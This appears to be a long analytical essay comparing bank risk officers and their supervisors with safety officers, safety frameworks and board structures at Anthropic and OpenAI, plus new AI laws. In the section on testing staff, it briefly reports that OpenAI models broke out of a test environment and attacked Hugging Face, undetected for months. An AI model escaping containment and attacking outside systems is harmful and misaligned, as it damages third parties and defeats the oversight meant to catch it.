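The SEC asked whether Lehman had reported the breach to the right people internally, and did nothing more. Its staff told Valukas that they didn't think it was their role to replace management's business judgment with their own. They also let Lehman leave commercial property out of its stress tests, which estimate losses in a crisis. The tests the SEC saw showed losses below $4 billion. When Lehman experimentally added the missing assets, the losses came to $9.4 billion in one test and $13.4 billion in another.

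Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, blamed the program's design when he closed it in September 2008, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work". But Valukas argues that the SEC had real authority, since Lehman could leave the program only by accepting European supervision. The SEC's own lawyers acknowledged that its staff had broad powers over the firm. Courthouse News reported that Cox's successor, Mary Schapiro, called the program flawed in design and never adequately staffed, but admitted that the SEC could have pushed its authority further. Whether the SEC lacked power or failed to use it, Lehman's executives had little to fear from it when they overruled their risk managers.

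Nobody could enforce the limits in court either. Valukas found no grounds for legal claims over the executives' decisions to exceed them, because the executives had expected the deals to make money. Lehman had written its own limits, as AI developers write their own safety frameworks, and it changed them when they interfered with business.

### MF Global and the European bonds

MF Global, a commodities broker, hired Michael Roseman as CRO in 2008, after one of its traders had lost $141 million on wheat. Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs, became chief executive in 2010 and began buying bonds issued by Italy, Spain and other troubled European governments with borrowed money. A congressional subcommittee investigated the firm's collapse.

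Roseman worried mainly about cash. Even if every government repaid its bonds, a fall in their price would let MF Global's lenders demand more collateral, which the firm might not have. He warned Corzine and, in late 2010, the directors, who approved a larger position anyway. In January 2011 he learned that the firm was replacing him, and he left in March. His removal looks like punishment, but Corzine was also trying to turn a broker into an investment bank and may have wanted a different kind of CRO. The new CRO, Michael Stockman, was comfortable with the bonds at first, but by that summer he was also warning about cash.

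No agency supervised all of MF Global the way bank supervisors oversee a whole bank. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversaw its US brokerage and left much of the routine checking to industry bodies. One of these, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, began asking about the European bonds in mid-2011 and concluded that the firm needed more capital to cover them. The SEC agreed, and the firm had to comply in August. By then the position was above $6 billion. Lenders and customers lost confidence in October, and the firm filed for bankruptcy on October 31. About $1.6 billion of customers' money was missing, though the customers eventually got it back.

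Regulators acted on the bonds only after the CRO who had objected to them was gone. This case supports the weak form of the dependence claim better than Lehman does, because an outside body made the position more expensive once it looked at it. If Roseman could have told the directors in 2010 that this was coming, he would have had a stronger argument than his own forecast of a cash shortage.

### HBOS and Silicon Valley Bank under full supervision

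The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had the power to approve senior appointments at HBOS, a large bank that needed rescuing in 2008. A supervisor with that power might protect risk officers better than one without it.

Paul Moore ran regulatory risk at HBOS. In 2004 he warned its directors that the bank was pushing staff so hard to sell that they might be selling customers unsuitable products, and that its controls had not kept up. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him late that year, saying a reorganization had made his job redundant. HBOS then put a sales manager, Jo Dawson, in charge of risk. Moore said she had never worked as a risk manager.

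In its reviews, the FSA had told HBOS that the bank's risk functions needed more influence over the business, and it learned of Moore's allegations in December 2004. HBOS had its auditor, KPMG, investigate them. KPMG concluded that the bank had acted properly, and the FSA accepted this. Moore had signed a confidentiality agreement, so the public heard his account only in February 2009, when he gave evidence to a parliamentary committee. Crosby, who had meanwhile become the FSA's deputy chairman, resigned from that post the same week.

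HBOS might well have failed even if it had kept Moore. His warnings were mainly about sales to ordinary customers, whereas the bank's largest losses came from corporate lending, much of it on property. But the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which reported on the failure in 2013, found that the central risk function was weak in general and blamed the chief executives for designing it that way. The FSA's approval power did not prevent this, because it let the FSA judge whether Moore's successor was fit for the job but not why the job was vacant. The UK rule that a named senior manager must safeguard the risk function's independence came later.

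Silicon Valley Bank had no CRO for much of the year before it failed, although federal rules required a company of its size to have one. The CRO stopped doing the job in April 2022, and her successor started about eight months later. The Federal Reserve knew that the company managed its risks badly. In May 2022 it issued formal findings on the board's oversight, the risk-management program and internal audit, and in August it downgraded the company's rating for governance and controls. It was also preparing a memorandum of understanding, a nonpublic agreement in which a bank commits itself to improvements, but had not finished it when the bank collapsed in March 2023. Tarullo thinks supervision there "fell woefully short". None of the Federal Reserve's actions made the bank fix its risk management in time.

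### Wells Fargo and the officer who did not object

At Wells Fargo, the supervisor punished a risk officer for not objecting enough. Claudia Russ Anderson was the group risk officer of the community bank, the division that ran Wells Fargo's roughly 6,000 branches, from 2004 to 2016. She reported to the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, and from 2013 also to the bank's CRO, Michael Loughlin. Under pressure to meet sales goals, branch employees were opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Regulators estimate that there were millions of these accounts, though defense lawyers dispute how the regulators made their estimates.

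Michael Hsu, the OCC's acting head, found in the *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) that Russ Anderson knew the sales goals were unreasonable and that the bank's own policies required her to challenge them. In a 2013 email, she had questioned a goal that encouraged staff to sell customers more than one savings account for each checking account, writing that her own family needed only one. But Hsu found little evidence that she had raised the issue with Tolstedt or Loughlin. Loughlin testified that she should have brought the problem to him more aggressively.

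Russ Anderson said that she had challenged the goals orally. She also argued that other executives already knew about the misconduct, that she couldn't lower the goals on her own, and that the bank would have ignored or replaced even Tolstedt if she had proposed abolishing them. Hsu replied that even if all this were true, she still had a duty to object. As far as he could establish, nobody had overruled her, because she had not seriously objected.

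An OCC examiner discussed some 700 whistleblower complaints with Tolstedt in January 2010, but the agency did not follow up properly, according to its 2017 review of its own work. By 2015 examiners were asking Russ Anderson directly about sales misconduct. According to Hsu, she told them about 190 firings for it, although she had known since 2013 that the bank was firing 1,000 or more people a year for it. She also said that nobody lost their job for missing sales goals. She didn't mention that the division's monitoring for one common type of fake activity flagged only the most extreme cases, which for several months in 2014 and 2015 meant about four employees a month.

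Russ Anderson disputes the charges. In American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, she said the OCC had paid little attention to sales practices until the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank in May 2015. She also recalled that the retail unit had assigned her to repair its relationship with the OCC, and that the regulators became "very happy with us".

If Hsu's findings were right, Russ Anderson, who was on good terms with the supervisor, used her position to shield the business from the supervisor. The dependence claim assumes instead that a risk officer passes on bad news and gains influence from the supervisor's reaction. Russ Anderson had a strong reason to withhold bad news, because it would have hurt the executive she reported to.

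The OCC charged her in 2020 and asked for a $5 million fine. After a 38-day hearing, an administrative judge recommended $10 million, and in January 2025 Hsu fined her that amount and banned her from banking. She appealed the next day.

Neither penalty is now in force. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2025), which she signed that October, sets aside Hsu's decision. She pays nothing and can work in banking again, but she must obey the law in any banking job and show the order to the head of any bank that wants to hire her. She admitted none of Hsu's findings, and the order is not a ruling on the merits. The OCC may still use the conduct to show a pattern if it brings another case against her.

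The OCC told Banking Dive that the evidence fully supported its actions and that Russ Anderson had lost millions of dollars in pay to clawbacks. Loughlin, the bank's CRO, settled for a fine of $1.25 million, and John Stumpf, the chief executive, for $17.5 million. Two former audit executives, whom Hsu had ordered to pay a total of $8.5 million, settled for $150,000.

### Does personal liability strengthen a risk officer?

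Hsu faulted Russ Anderson for keeping quiet, and would have done so even if speaking up had been hopeless. Such liability can help an officer who has no power to change a sales goal, because it gives the officer a reason to object, and an objection puts pressure on others. If Russ Anderson had sent Loughlin a blunt memo in 2013, Loughlin could not easily have said later that he didn't know, so he would have had a personal reason to confront Tolstedt.

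But a memo on file also protects an officer who then drops the matter. Hsu said that Russ Anderson should have pushed for specific changes, such as a formal policy against firing people for missing their goals. But an agency can prove much more easily that an officer never raised a problem than that the officer gave up too soon.

Liability may also make officers more guarded with examiners. Christopher McNeil, the judge who heard the case, told American Banker that an agency can gather evidence inside a company for years before it brings charges. A CRO who frankly tells an examiner that a control isn't working may be supplying some of that evidence. Lying to the examiner is a crime, so a nervous CRO is more likely to bring a lawyer and answer only exactly what is asked. Russ Anderson said she hadn't mentioned the monitoring thresholds because nobody had asked about them. If fear of liability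 makes such answers more common, supervisors will learn less from the people best placed to warn them.

The Wells Fargo penalties were also slow and hard to predict. Russ Anderson left her post in 2016, received a $10 million fine in 2025 and saw it fall to zero within the year. McNeil speculated that the OCC had settled because it didn't expect the appeals courts to support it. A risk officer today might conclude that the agency can't get a large fine upheld. Or the officer might notice that Russ Anderson faced the case for nine years and feared bankruptcy, and that defending her and the two auditors probably cost tens of millions of dollars, which the bank's insurance covered. An officer who had done everything right could face much of the same ordeal. That could discourage good candidates from taking the job without doing much to change how risk officers behave.

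One case can't settle the question, but liability seems most likely to help when the people who overrule the risk officer face it too. Stumpf and Tolstedt both received bans from banking, and theirs are still in force. A chief executive who remembers those bans has a reason to read the risk officer's memo. If only the risk officer is liable, the chief executive can treat the memo as an attempt to avoid blame.

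### Citing the regulator in an argument

None of these inquiries describes a risk officer who won an argument by warning that the regulator would object, and field research on that tactic seems to be scarce. Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, studied how bank risk managers gain influence, using two detailed case studies and 53 interviews at five other banks. At one bank, risk managers set themselves apart as experts by measuring more and more kinds of risk and using the results to judge the performance of business units. At the other, they kept measurement simple and worked closely with business heads, offering scenarios and their own judgment about risks that nobody could measure. Regulation helped the risk managers who did the measuring, because international rules required banks to hold capital in line with their overall risks. Risk managers can therefore benefit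 from a regulator without mentioning it. But Mikes set out to study how they define their expertise, not to test whether threats of regulatory trouble change decisions. Holmquist's memory of warning managers about "a regulatory trigger" is still among the more direct evidence on that question.

### What failures can show

| Firm | Risk officer's objection | Who overruled it | What the supervisor knew | What the supervisor did |
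|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers | The firm was exceeding its risk limits | Top executives | The SEC knew of the breaches in 2007 | Asked whether Lehman had reported them internally |
| MF Global | The firm might run out of cash if its European bonds fell in price | Chief executive and board | Regulators focused on the bonds after the CRO had left | Required more capital |
| HBOS | Sales pressure had outrun controls | Chief executive | The FSA knew of the dismissal and had criticized the risk functions | Accepted a report that cleared the bank |
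| Silicon Valley Bank | None for about eight months, while the post was vacant | Nobody | The Federal Reserve knew of weak risk management | Issued findings and lowered a rating |
| Wells Fargo's community bank | Little or none on record | Nobody | The OCC knew of complaints by 2010 | Fined and banned the officer, then dropped both penalties |

Supervision differed greatly between these firms, but things went badly at all of them. Investigators write reports like these only when something has gone badly wrong, so these cases are not evidence that supervisors make no difference.

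Suppose CROs at closely supervised banks object to 100 dangerous plans and stop 90 of them, while CROs at loosely supervised firms object to another 100 and stop 50. If every plan that went ahead led to a disaster and an inquiry, there would be 10 inquiry reports on the closely supervised banks and 50 on the other firms. The CRO would have been overruled in all 60 cases, so someone who read two or three reports from each group would see no difference, even though CROs at the closely supervised banks had stopped far more of the plans they objected to.

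Cases in which a risk officer succeeded are hard to find, because examination findings are mostly confidential and banks have little reason to announce loans they turned down. Participants' memories are not a reliable substitute, since after a collapse everyone involved has a reason to remember objecting.

A single failure can still disprove a general claim. HBOS shows that a supervisor's power to approve appointments does not always protect a risk officer, and Lehman shows that a supervisor can know about a breach and let it continue. But failures cannot refute the strong claim that risk officers' objections succeed only at supervised firms. Refuting it would take examples of successful objections at unsupervised firms, which official investigators have no reason to look for.

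## Company documents: what an AI risk officer can wield without a regulator

AI developers have no equivalent of a bank supervisor, so they are a good place to look for risk officers who win arguments without one. In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had reached a threshold the company calls critical. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI has not said who made that decision, so outsiders can't tell whether a risk officer overcame resistance or nobody resisted.

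The companies' published rules are easier to check, because anyone can read them to see who decides whether to release a model and work out who could take that power away.

### Who decides on a release

The Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the company's closest equivalent to a CRO. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for training and releasing models. The officer's listed duties also include approving such decisions. On paper, this gives the officer more authority than most bank CROs, who can only advise.

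However, the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two. It also has no rule on who appoints the officer, sets their pay or can dismiss them. If both must approve a release, the officer has a veto, but a chief executive who can replace the officer can also get rid of the veto.

OpenAI's risk officers advise. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders recommends the safeguards that a powerful model needs. The group reviews reports on the model and its safeguards, judges how much risk remains and advises on whether to release, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. The company's leadership can reject the advice. The final decision belongs to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the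 Power to Stop an AI Company?*

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers what California and EU law require. The Safety Advisory Group can propose changes to it, but so can several executives, and the legal department decides which changes are necessary. Important changes go to a board committee "for oversight", which seems to mean that the committee reviews them but its approval isn't required.

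| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges severe risks? | Staff experts, then the officer and the chief executive | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Does that person or group decide? | The officer decides jointly with the chief executive | The group advises, and the chief executive or a delegate decides |
| Who can overrule them? | No published rule for a dispute with the chief executive | The chief executive, and above him a committee of the nonprofit's board |
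| Who can remove them? | No published rule | The leadership, which appoints the group |
| Who can rewrite the rules? | The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust | The legal department runs the process for the legal framework, and a board committee oversees it |

### Rules that a company can rewrite

A bank's chief risk officer can cite a capital requirement that the chief executive can't change, while an AI risk officer has to cite a safety framework that the company wrote itself.

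Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, came close to a hard limit. The company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make companies work urgently on safety. A company that has promised not to train a model without certain protections must have them ready before it can start training.

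Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause and careless ones don't, the careless ones will set the pace. In Bouvard and Lee's model of trading firms, a firm that stops to check its risks likewise loses business to rivals that don't.

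Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then wait until its own precautions are as good. Neither promise applies in a close race against rivals whose precautions are weak or unknown. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

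As a result, an officer in a close race can no longer point to a promise to stop, as was possible in 2025, and has to persuade the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits. Anthropic itself comes close to asking for a supervisor when it writes that the best way to implement its recommendations for the whole industry is probably to have third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate.

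Anthropic has made smaller changes as well:

- In October 2024 it doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It had just missed the old deadline by three days, and Anthropic (2026) explains that the longer interval avoids rushed, lower-quality tests.
- On May 14, 2025, it narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, which no longer covers sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic's explanation was that few employees would be capable of stealing a model, and that the danger it had in mind came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards.
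- In July 2026 it stopped promising to share completely unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance. At least 200 employees will still get them. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

Each of these reasons may be sound, but the company judges them itself, as Lehman's executives did when they raised the firm's risk limit, and that is a problem for a risk officer. Anthropic does publish and explain its changes, which lets critics assess them. Not every change has loosened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust that helps govern it the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

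OpenAI similarly added a provision in April 2025 that allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### What a chief executive can take away

A policy that only the board can change gives Anthropic's officer the power to sign off on releases, so Amodei can't formally abolish that power on his own. He might still be able to weaken it by choosing an officer who agrees with him. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, so it has no sign-off power.

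Testing staff are easier to take away. An officer without testers must rely on what the product team reports, much as a CRO without analysts would have to trust the lending department's property valuations. In July 2026, OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Weeks earlier, it had emerged that the company's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that nobody had caught the breakout for months.

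Nobody appears to have lost a job in the split. Senior staff in other teams took over the work, with one person responsible for biological risks, for example, and another for cyber risks. But The Next Web argues that no single team now sees all the risks together. OpenAI still noticed the cyber threshold a month later and slowed down, so the split evidently didn't stop the testing. The split may matter more when a model is moderately worrying in several areas and nobody is responsible for assessing the combined risk.

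Computing power is a similar problem, because safety tests and research compete for it with new products. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Anthropic's policy makes its officer responsible for overseeing whether safety work gets enough resources, but doesn't reserve a budget or a share of computing power for it.

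Neither developer's framework protects a risk officer's pay or tenure, whereas the OCC's guidelines give a bank's directors a say over its CRO's pay and removal. The form of pay may also be a problem. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. An officer with even a small stake in a company of that size could stand to gain or lose a great deal of money on its next release. Sharing in the gains could reduce the officer's influence, as in the model of Landier and colleagues.

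### What a board can give or withhold

Anthropic's directors hear about risk decisions mostly after they are made. Once the chief executive and the officer have approved a risk report, they must promptly share it with the board and the trust, along with their decision and colleagues' criticisms. Two directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up a safety and risk committee. The officer can presumably talk to them, but no published rule entitles the officer to meet directors without the chief executive. Amodei, the chief executive, is also a director, and his sister Daniela chairs the board.

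One important exception concerns a head of product who argues that a dangerous model is acceptable because rivals already offer equally dangerous ones. If this argument, which Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report.

This exception could help the officer a lot, because a company in a race will often be tempted to use that argument. It puts the decision in front of people who don't run the product business. But the policy doesn't say who judges whether the argument played a major role. A chief executive who wants to avoid the board could emphasize the model's benefits instead. The officer, who has to approve the same report, is well placed to object.

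Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets an update on these reports every quarter. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, staff can send it to a director. Such reports could expose an officer who quietly goes along with a breach. They don't help with a release that follows the policy but is still a bad idea.

A board can also have less power than its legal documents suggest. OpenAI's directors fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. The directors could not enforce a decision that staff and investors opposed, and an AI risk officer with the board's full support would face the same limit. An independent review later attributed the firing to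 a breakdown in trust and not to safety concerns, as Stokel-Walker recounts, so the episode doesn't show how a safety objection would fare.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic tried to deal with this by splitting control between people with no financial stake and the company's founders. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. Its trustees may not have a financial interest in the company. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the lawyers who drafted the arrangement described the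 trustees as experts in AI and ethics.

The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the other directors. If most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The trust's share has no end date, but according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their joint holding company for 90 days.

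The trust fills four of the board's seven seats. But if it picks a new "designated" director for one of those four, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of the company's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on that committee. The trust alone therefore controls three directors and the founders can elect three, so the employees may choose the director with the deciding vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

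In October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats was also empty, which left the trust with three of the six sitting directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post written before the filing, the chief executive could break a tie at that time.

A risk officer could still get help from the trustees. They receive regular briefings on risk, and they can demand an outside review if they suspect that the chief executive has dismissed a serious concern. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) credits the trust with the power to stop company decisions. The safety policy clearly gives the trustees one such power, to refuse approval when the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing. Otherwise they would have to work through the directors, and replacing directors would probably be too slow to stop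 a release planned for next week.

In October the trustees were a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees will depend on the officer to explain what a test result means. This gives influence to an officer who is willing to object, but makes it hard for the trustees to notice one who isn't.

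The trustees' independence also depends partly on trust. They choose their own successors, but the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Neither the founders nor investors can abolish the structure alone, because changing it would take agreement from several parties.

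The founders' share protects a risk officer from outside shareholders who want faster releases, because those shareholders can't win a vote against the founders. It doesn't help if the founders also want faster releases.

Guardians of a company's mission can also be expensive. The consumer goods company Unilever owned the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission. After a political dispute over the brand led to boycotts in July 2021, Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value over the following months, Fortune (2026) reports. Fried, a critic of the arrangement, told Fortune that the guardians could act as they liked, however much they harmed Unilever. Yet Unilever later fired the brand's chief executive after informing the independent board. So even a board that was hard to remove, and that critics considered too powerful, couldn't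 protect an executive's job.

### OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general

OpenAI has an internal check backed by state attorneys general. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of the shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the change because they oversee charities, and both obtained commitments before letting it go ahead.

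Under OpenAI's agreement with California, its foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker distinguishes having this legal right from using it. OpenAI also agreed that the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety and security decisions.

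The committee's power to halt a release matters because an AI risk officer who loses under the company's rules can still persuade the committee to use it. This power is also harder to withdraw than anything in a voluntary framework, because OpenAI's leaders would have to renegotiate with California or break the agreement to abolish it.

The committee's independence is less secure. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, said it is hard for people in that position "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

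An attorney general is also a weaker backer than a bank examiner, who routinely looks inside the bank. If the committee never learns of an objection, or learns of it and does nothing, OpenAI hasn't obviously broken its agreement, and an attorney general may have no reason to investigate. Aprill points out that outsiders struggle to judge how well OpenAI governs itself because the company doesn't have to publish much. So Altman has less reason to worry about an attorney general before a release than a bank's chief executive has to worry about the next examination.

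### Levers in the hands of outsiders

**Outside evaluators** can support an officer whose warnings management doubts. Under its policy, Anthropic must get an outside review if a model comes close to automating AI research and the public version of the risk report leaves out important information. The trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish any disagreement, except for confidential details. But they get the report around the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so they may well finish after the release. Anthropic calls this an experiment and hopes to get reviews done earlier. Under OpenAI's legal framework, the company "may" ask for outside advice but doesn't have to. Both companies decide how much access evaluators get, and their boards can change the terms.

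**A duty to publish dissent** would make it embarrassing to overrule the officer. Neither company has promised to publish its own risk officers' objections, but Anthropic circulates unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, who could notice if the public version sounds more reassuring. AI laws protect some employees who report such discrepancies to the authorities.

**Contracts** can help or hinder the officer. Anthropic's officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the safety policy, so the officer could object to a deal that promises a customer an untested model. A large customer could also insist on certain tests before it buys, though it could drop the demand at renewal. The known terms of Anthropic's investor contracts mostly encourage growth. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of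 funding to revenue targets. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has also committed to buy roughly $800 billion in computing power. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, so it could survive a delay of a few months, but it needs a lot of future revenue to pay for those commitments.

**Directors' legal duties** give the officer an argument with the board. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after customers died in a listeria outbreak, the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell for allegedly having no board-level system for monitoring food safety. An AI risk officer could reasonably tell directors that they need regular reports on the company's most dangerous models. But directors who receive the reports and then approve a risky release are probably safe, much as Valukas found no grounds for claims against the Lehman executives who knowingly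 exceeded their risk limits.

A public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests protects directors who put safety ahead of profit from lawsuits by investors. But the public cannot force directors to put safety first, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty.

Negligence law makes it risky for a company to ignore a risk officer's written objection. If a model causes harm and the victims sue, a memo in which the officer predicted that harm could help them prove that the company didn't take reasonable care. The officer can create this record without persuading the executives. Courts and legislators can reduce the legal pressure by limiting liability, and executives can reduce it by discouraging people from putting their doubts in writing. The pressure is also least useful for the worst risks, because no company could pay for the damage.

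**Resigning with a public statement** is the one power that nobody inside the company can take away from a risk officer, though companies have tried to attach a financial penalty to it. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. It released them from the agreements after journalists reported on the practice, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. Anthropic has promised not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

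An officer can resign only once, and afterwards the company has one fewer person who objects. Leike's resignation attracted a lot of attention, but OpenAI broke up his team anyway. Resignation probably works better as a threat, especially if other valuable employees might follow. In their 2023 revolt, OpenAI's staff showed how much power they have when they act together, though on that occasion they used it to bring the chief executive back.

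### The same objection in a bank and at Anthropic

Suppose a national bank with $300 billion in assets plans to launch an automated system for business loans on March 1. The CRO wants two more months because nobody has tested how the system would lend in a recession. Suppose also that Anthropic plans to release a new model that day, and its risk officer wants two more months because testers haven't finished checking whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Both chief executives want to keep the March 1 date.

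| Step | Large US national bank | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The officer objects | The CRO advises against the launch | The officer declines to approve the release |
| 2. The chief executive disagrees | The chief executive can usually overrule the CRO | There is no published rule for a deadlock. **The path ends here if the officer gives in or the chief executive can appoint someone else** |
| 3. Directors hear about it | Under OCC guidelines, the risk function should tell the board or its risk committee about the disagreement | The board learns of the decision, but has to approve it only if the case relies heavily on rivals' behavior. **Otherwise the path ends with the chief executive unless directors step in** |
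| 4. Directors support the release | The objection remains on file for examiners | **The path ends with the board**, unless the trust must also approve or chooses to replace directors |
| 5. Someone outside investigates | Examiners can read the file and question the CRO under oath | The trust can request a review by outsiders, who can publish criticism but can't order a change |
| 6. Someone outside acts | Examiners can issue an MRA if the practice could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm | Nobody does so under the company's own rules |

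At step 2, Anthropic's officer is in a better position than the CRO. A CRO normally has no veto, while Anthropic's chief executive would have to persuade or replace the officer, or ignore the policy. Any of these could cause trouble with staff and trustees. An officer with a strong reputation might well win at this point, and outsiders might never hear about it.

Bank examiners don't normally approve a launch in advance, so the bank could start lending on March 1 just as Anthropic could release its model. The bank's advantage is the examiner's later review. On February 28 its chief executive has to consider how an examiner will judge a file showing that the CRO asked for a recession test and management refused. The examiner would have to connect the missing test to material financial harm, which is plausible for a large lending program. If the bank lends carefully at first and corrects the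 problem in May, it may do little harm. Anthropic could also withdraw its model in May, since it runs Claude on computers it controls, but it couldn't take back anything a user had already learned about making a weapon.

At OpenAI, the officer's objection would be only a recommendation at step 2, so Altman could reject it immediately. But the objection could then go to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release under the agreement with California. OpenAI's officer starts with less power than Anthropic's but may have a stronger body to appeal to, provided someone takes the objection there before March 1.

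## AI laws in force: which parts of bank supervision they reproduce

Under Anthropic's own rules, nobody outside the company could order a change to the disputed March 1 release. Laws in California and the European Union already make AI developers answer to public authorities, and laws in New York and Illinois will do the same from the start of 2027. The three state laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

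The European Commission has more of a bank supervisor's powers than New York does, although New York's law looks the most like bank supervision because it puts AI oversight inside the state's bank regulator.

| Element | US banks | New York | California, Illinois and the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A bank needs a charter, which an agency can refuse | Large developers must register, but the law gives no ground for refusing them | Developers must notify the European Commission of their most powerful models. California has no registration |
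| Access to internal information | Examiners can read all records and question officers under oath | The state gets incident reports and quarterly risk summaries | California gets similar reports. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model |
| Routine examination | Every 12 to 18 months, and year-round at the largest banks | None | Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The Commission can evaluate models, but on no regular schedule |
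| Approval before release | Not normally for new products | None | None in California or the EU |
| Approval of the risk officer | Only at troubled banks, though UK supervisors approve CROs at healthy ones too | None | None in California or the EU |
| Required corrections | Examination findings and enforcement orders | None | The Commission can require safeguards or make a developer withdraw a model |
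| Penalties | Fines on banks and individuals, and bans on individuals | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, on companies only | California: up to $1 million per violation. EU: up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Protection against dismissal | At large national banks, OCC guidelines expect directors to approve a CRO's removal | None in the act, though a general state law protects whistleblowers | California protects employees who assess severe risks. EU law protects whistleblowers |
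| Fees on regulated firms | National banks pay for the OCC | Large developers pay for the AI office | None in California or the EU |

### New York's AI office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties and all of its million-dollar fines apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. She signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

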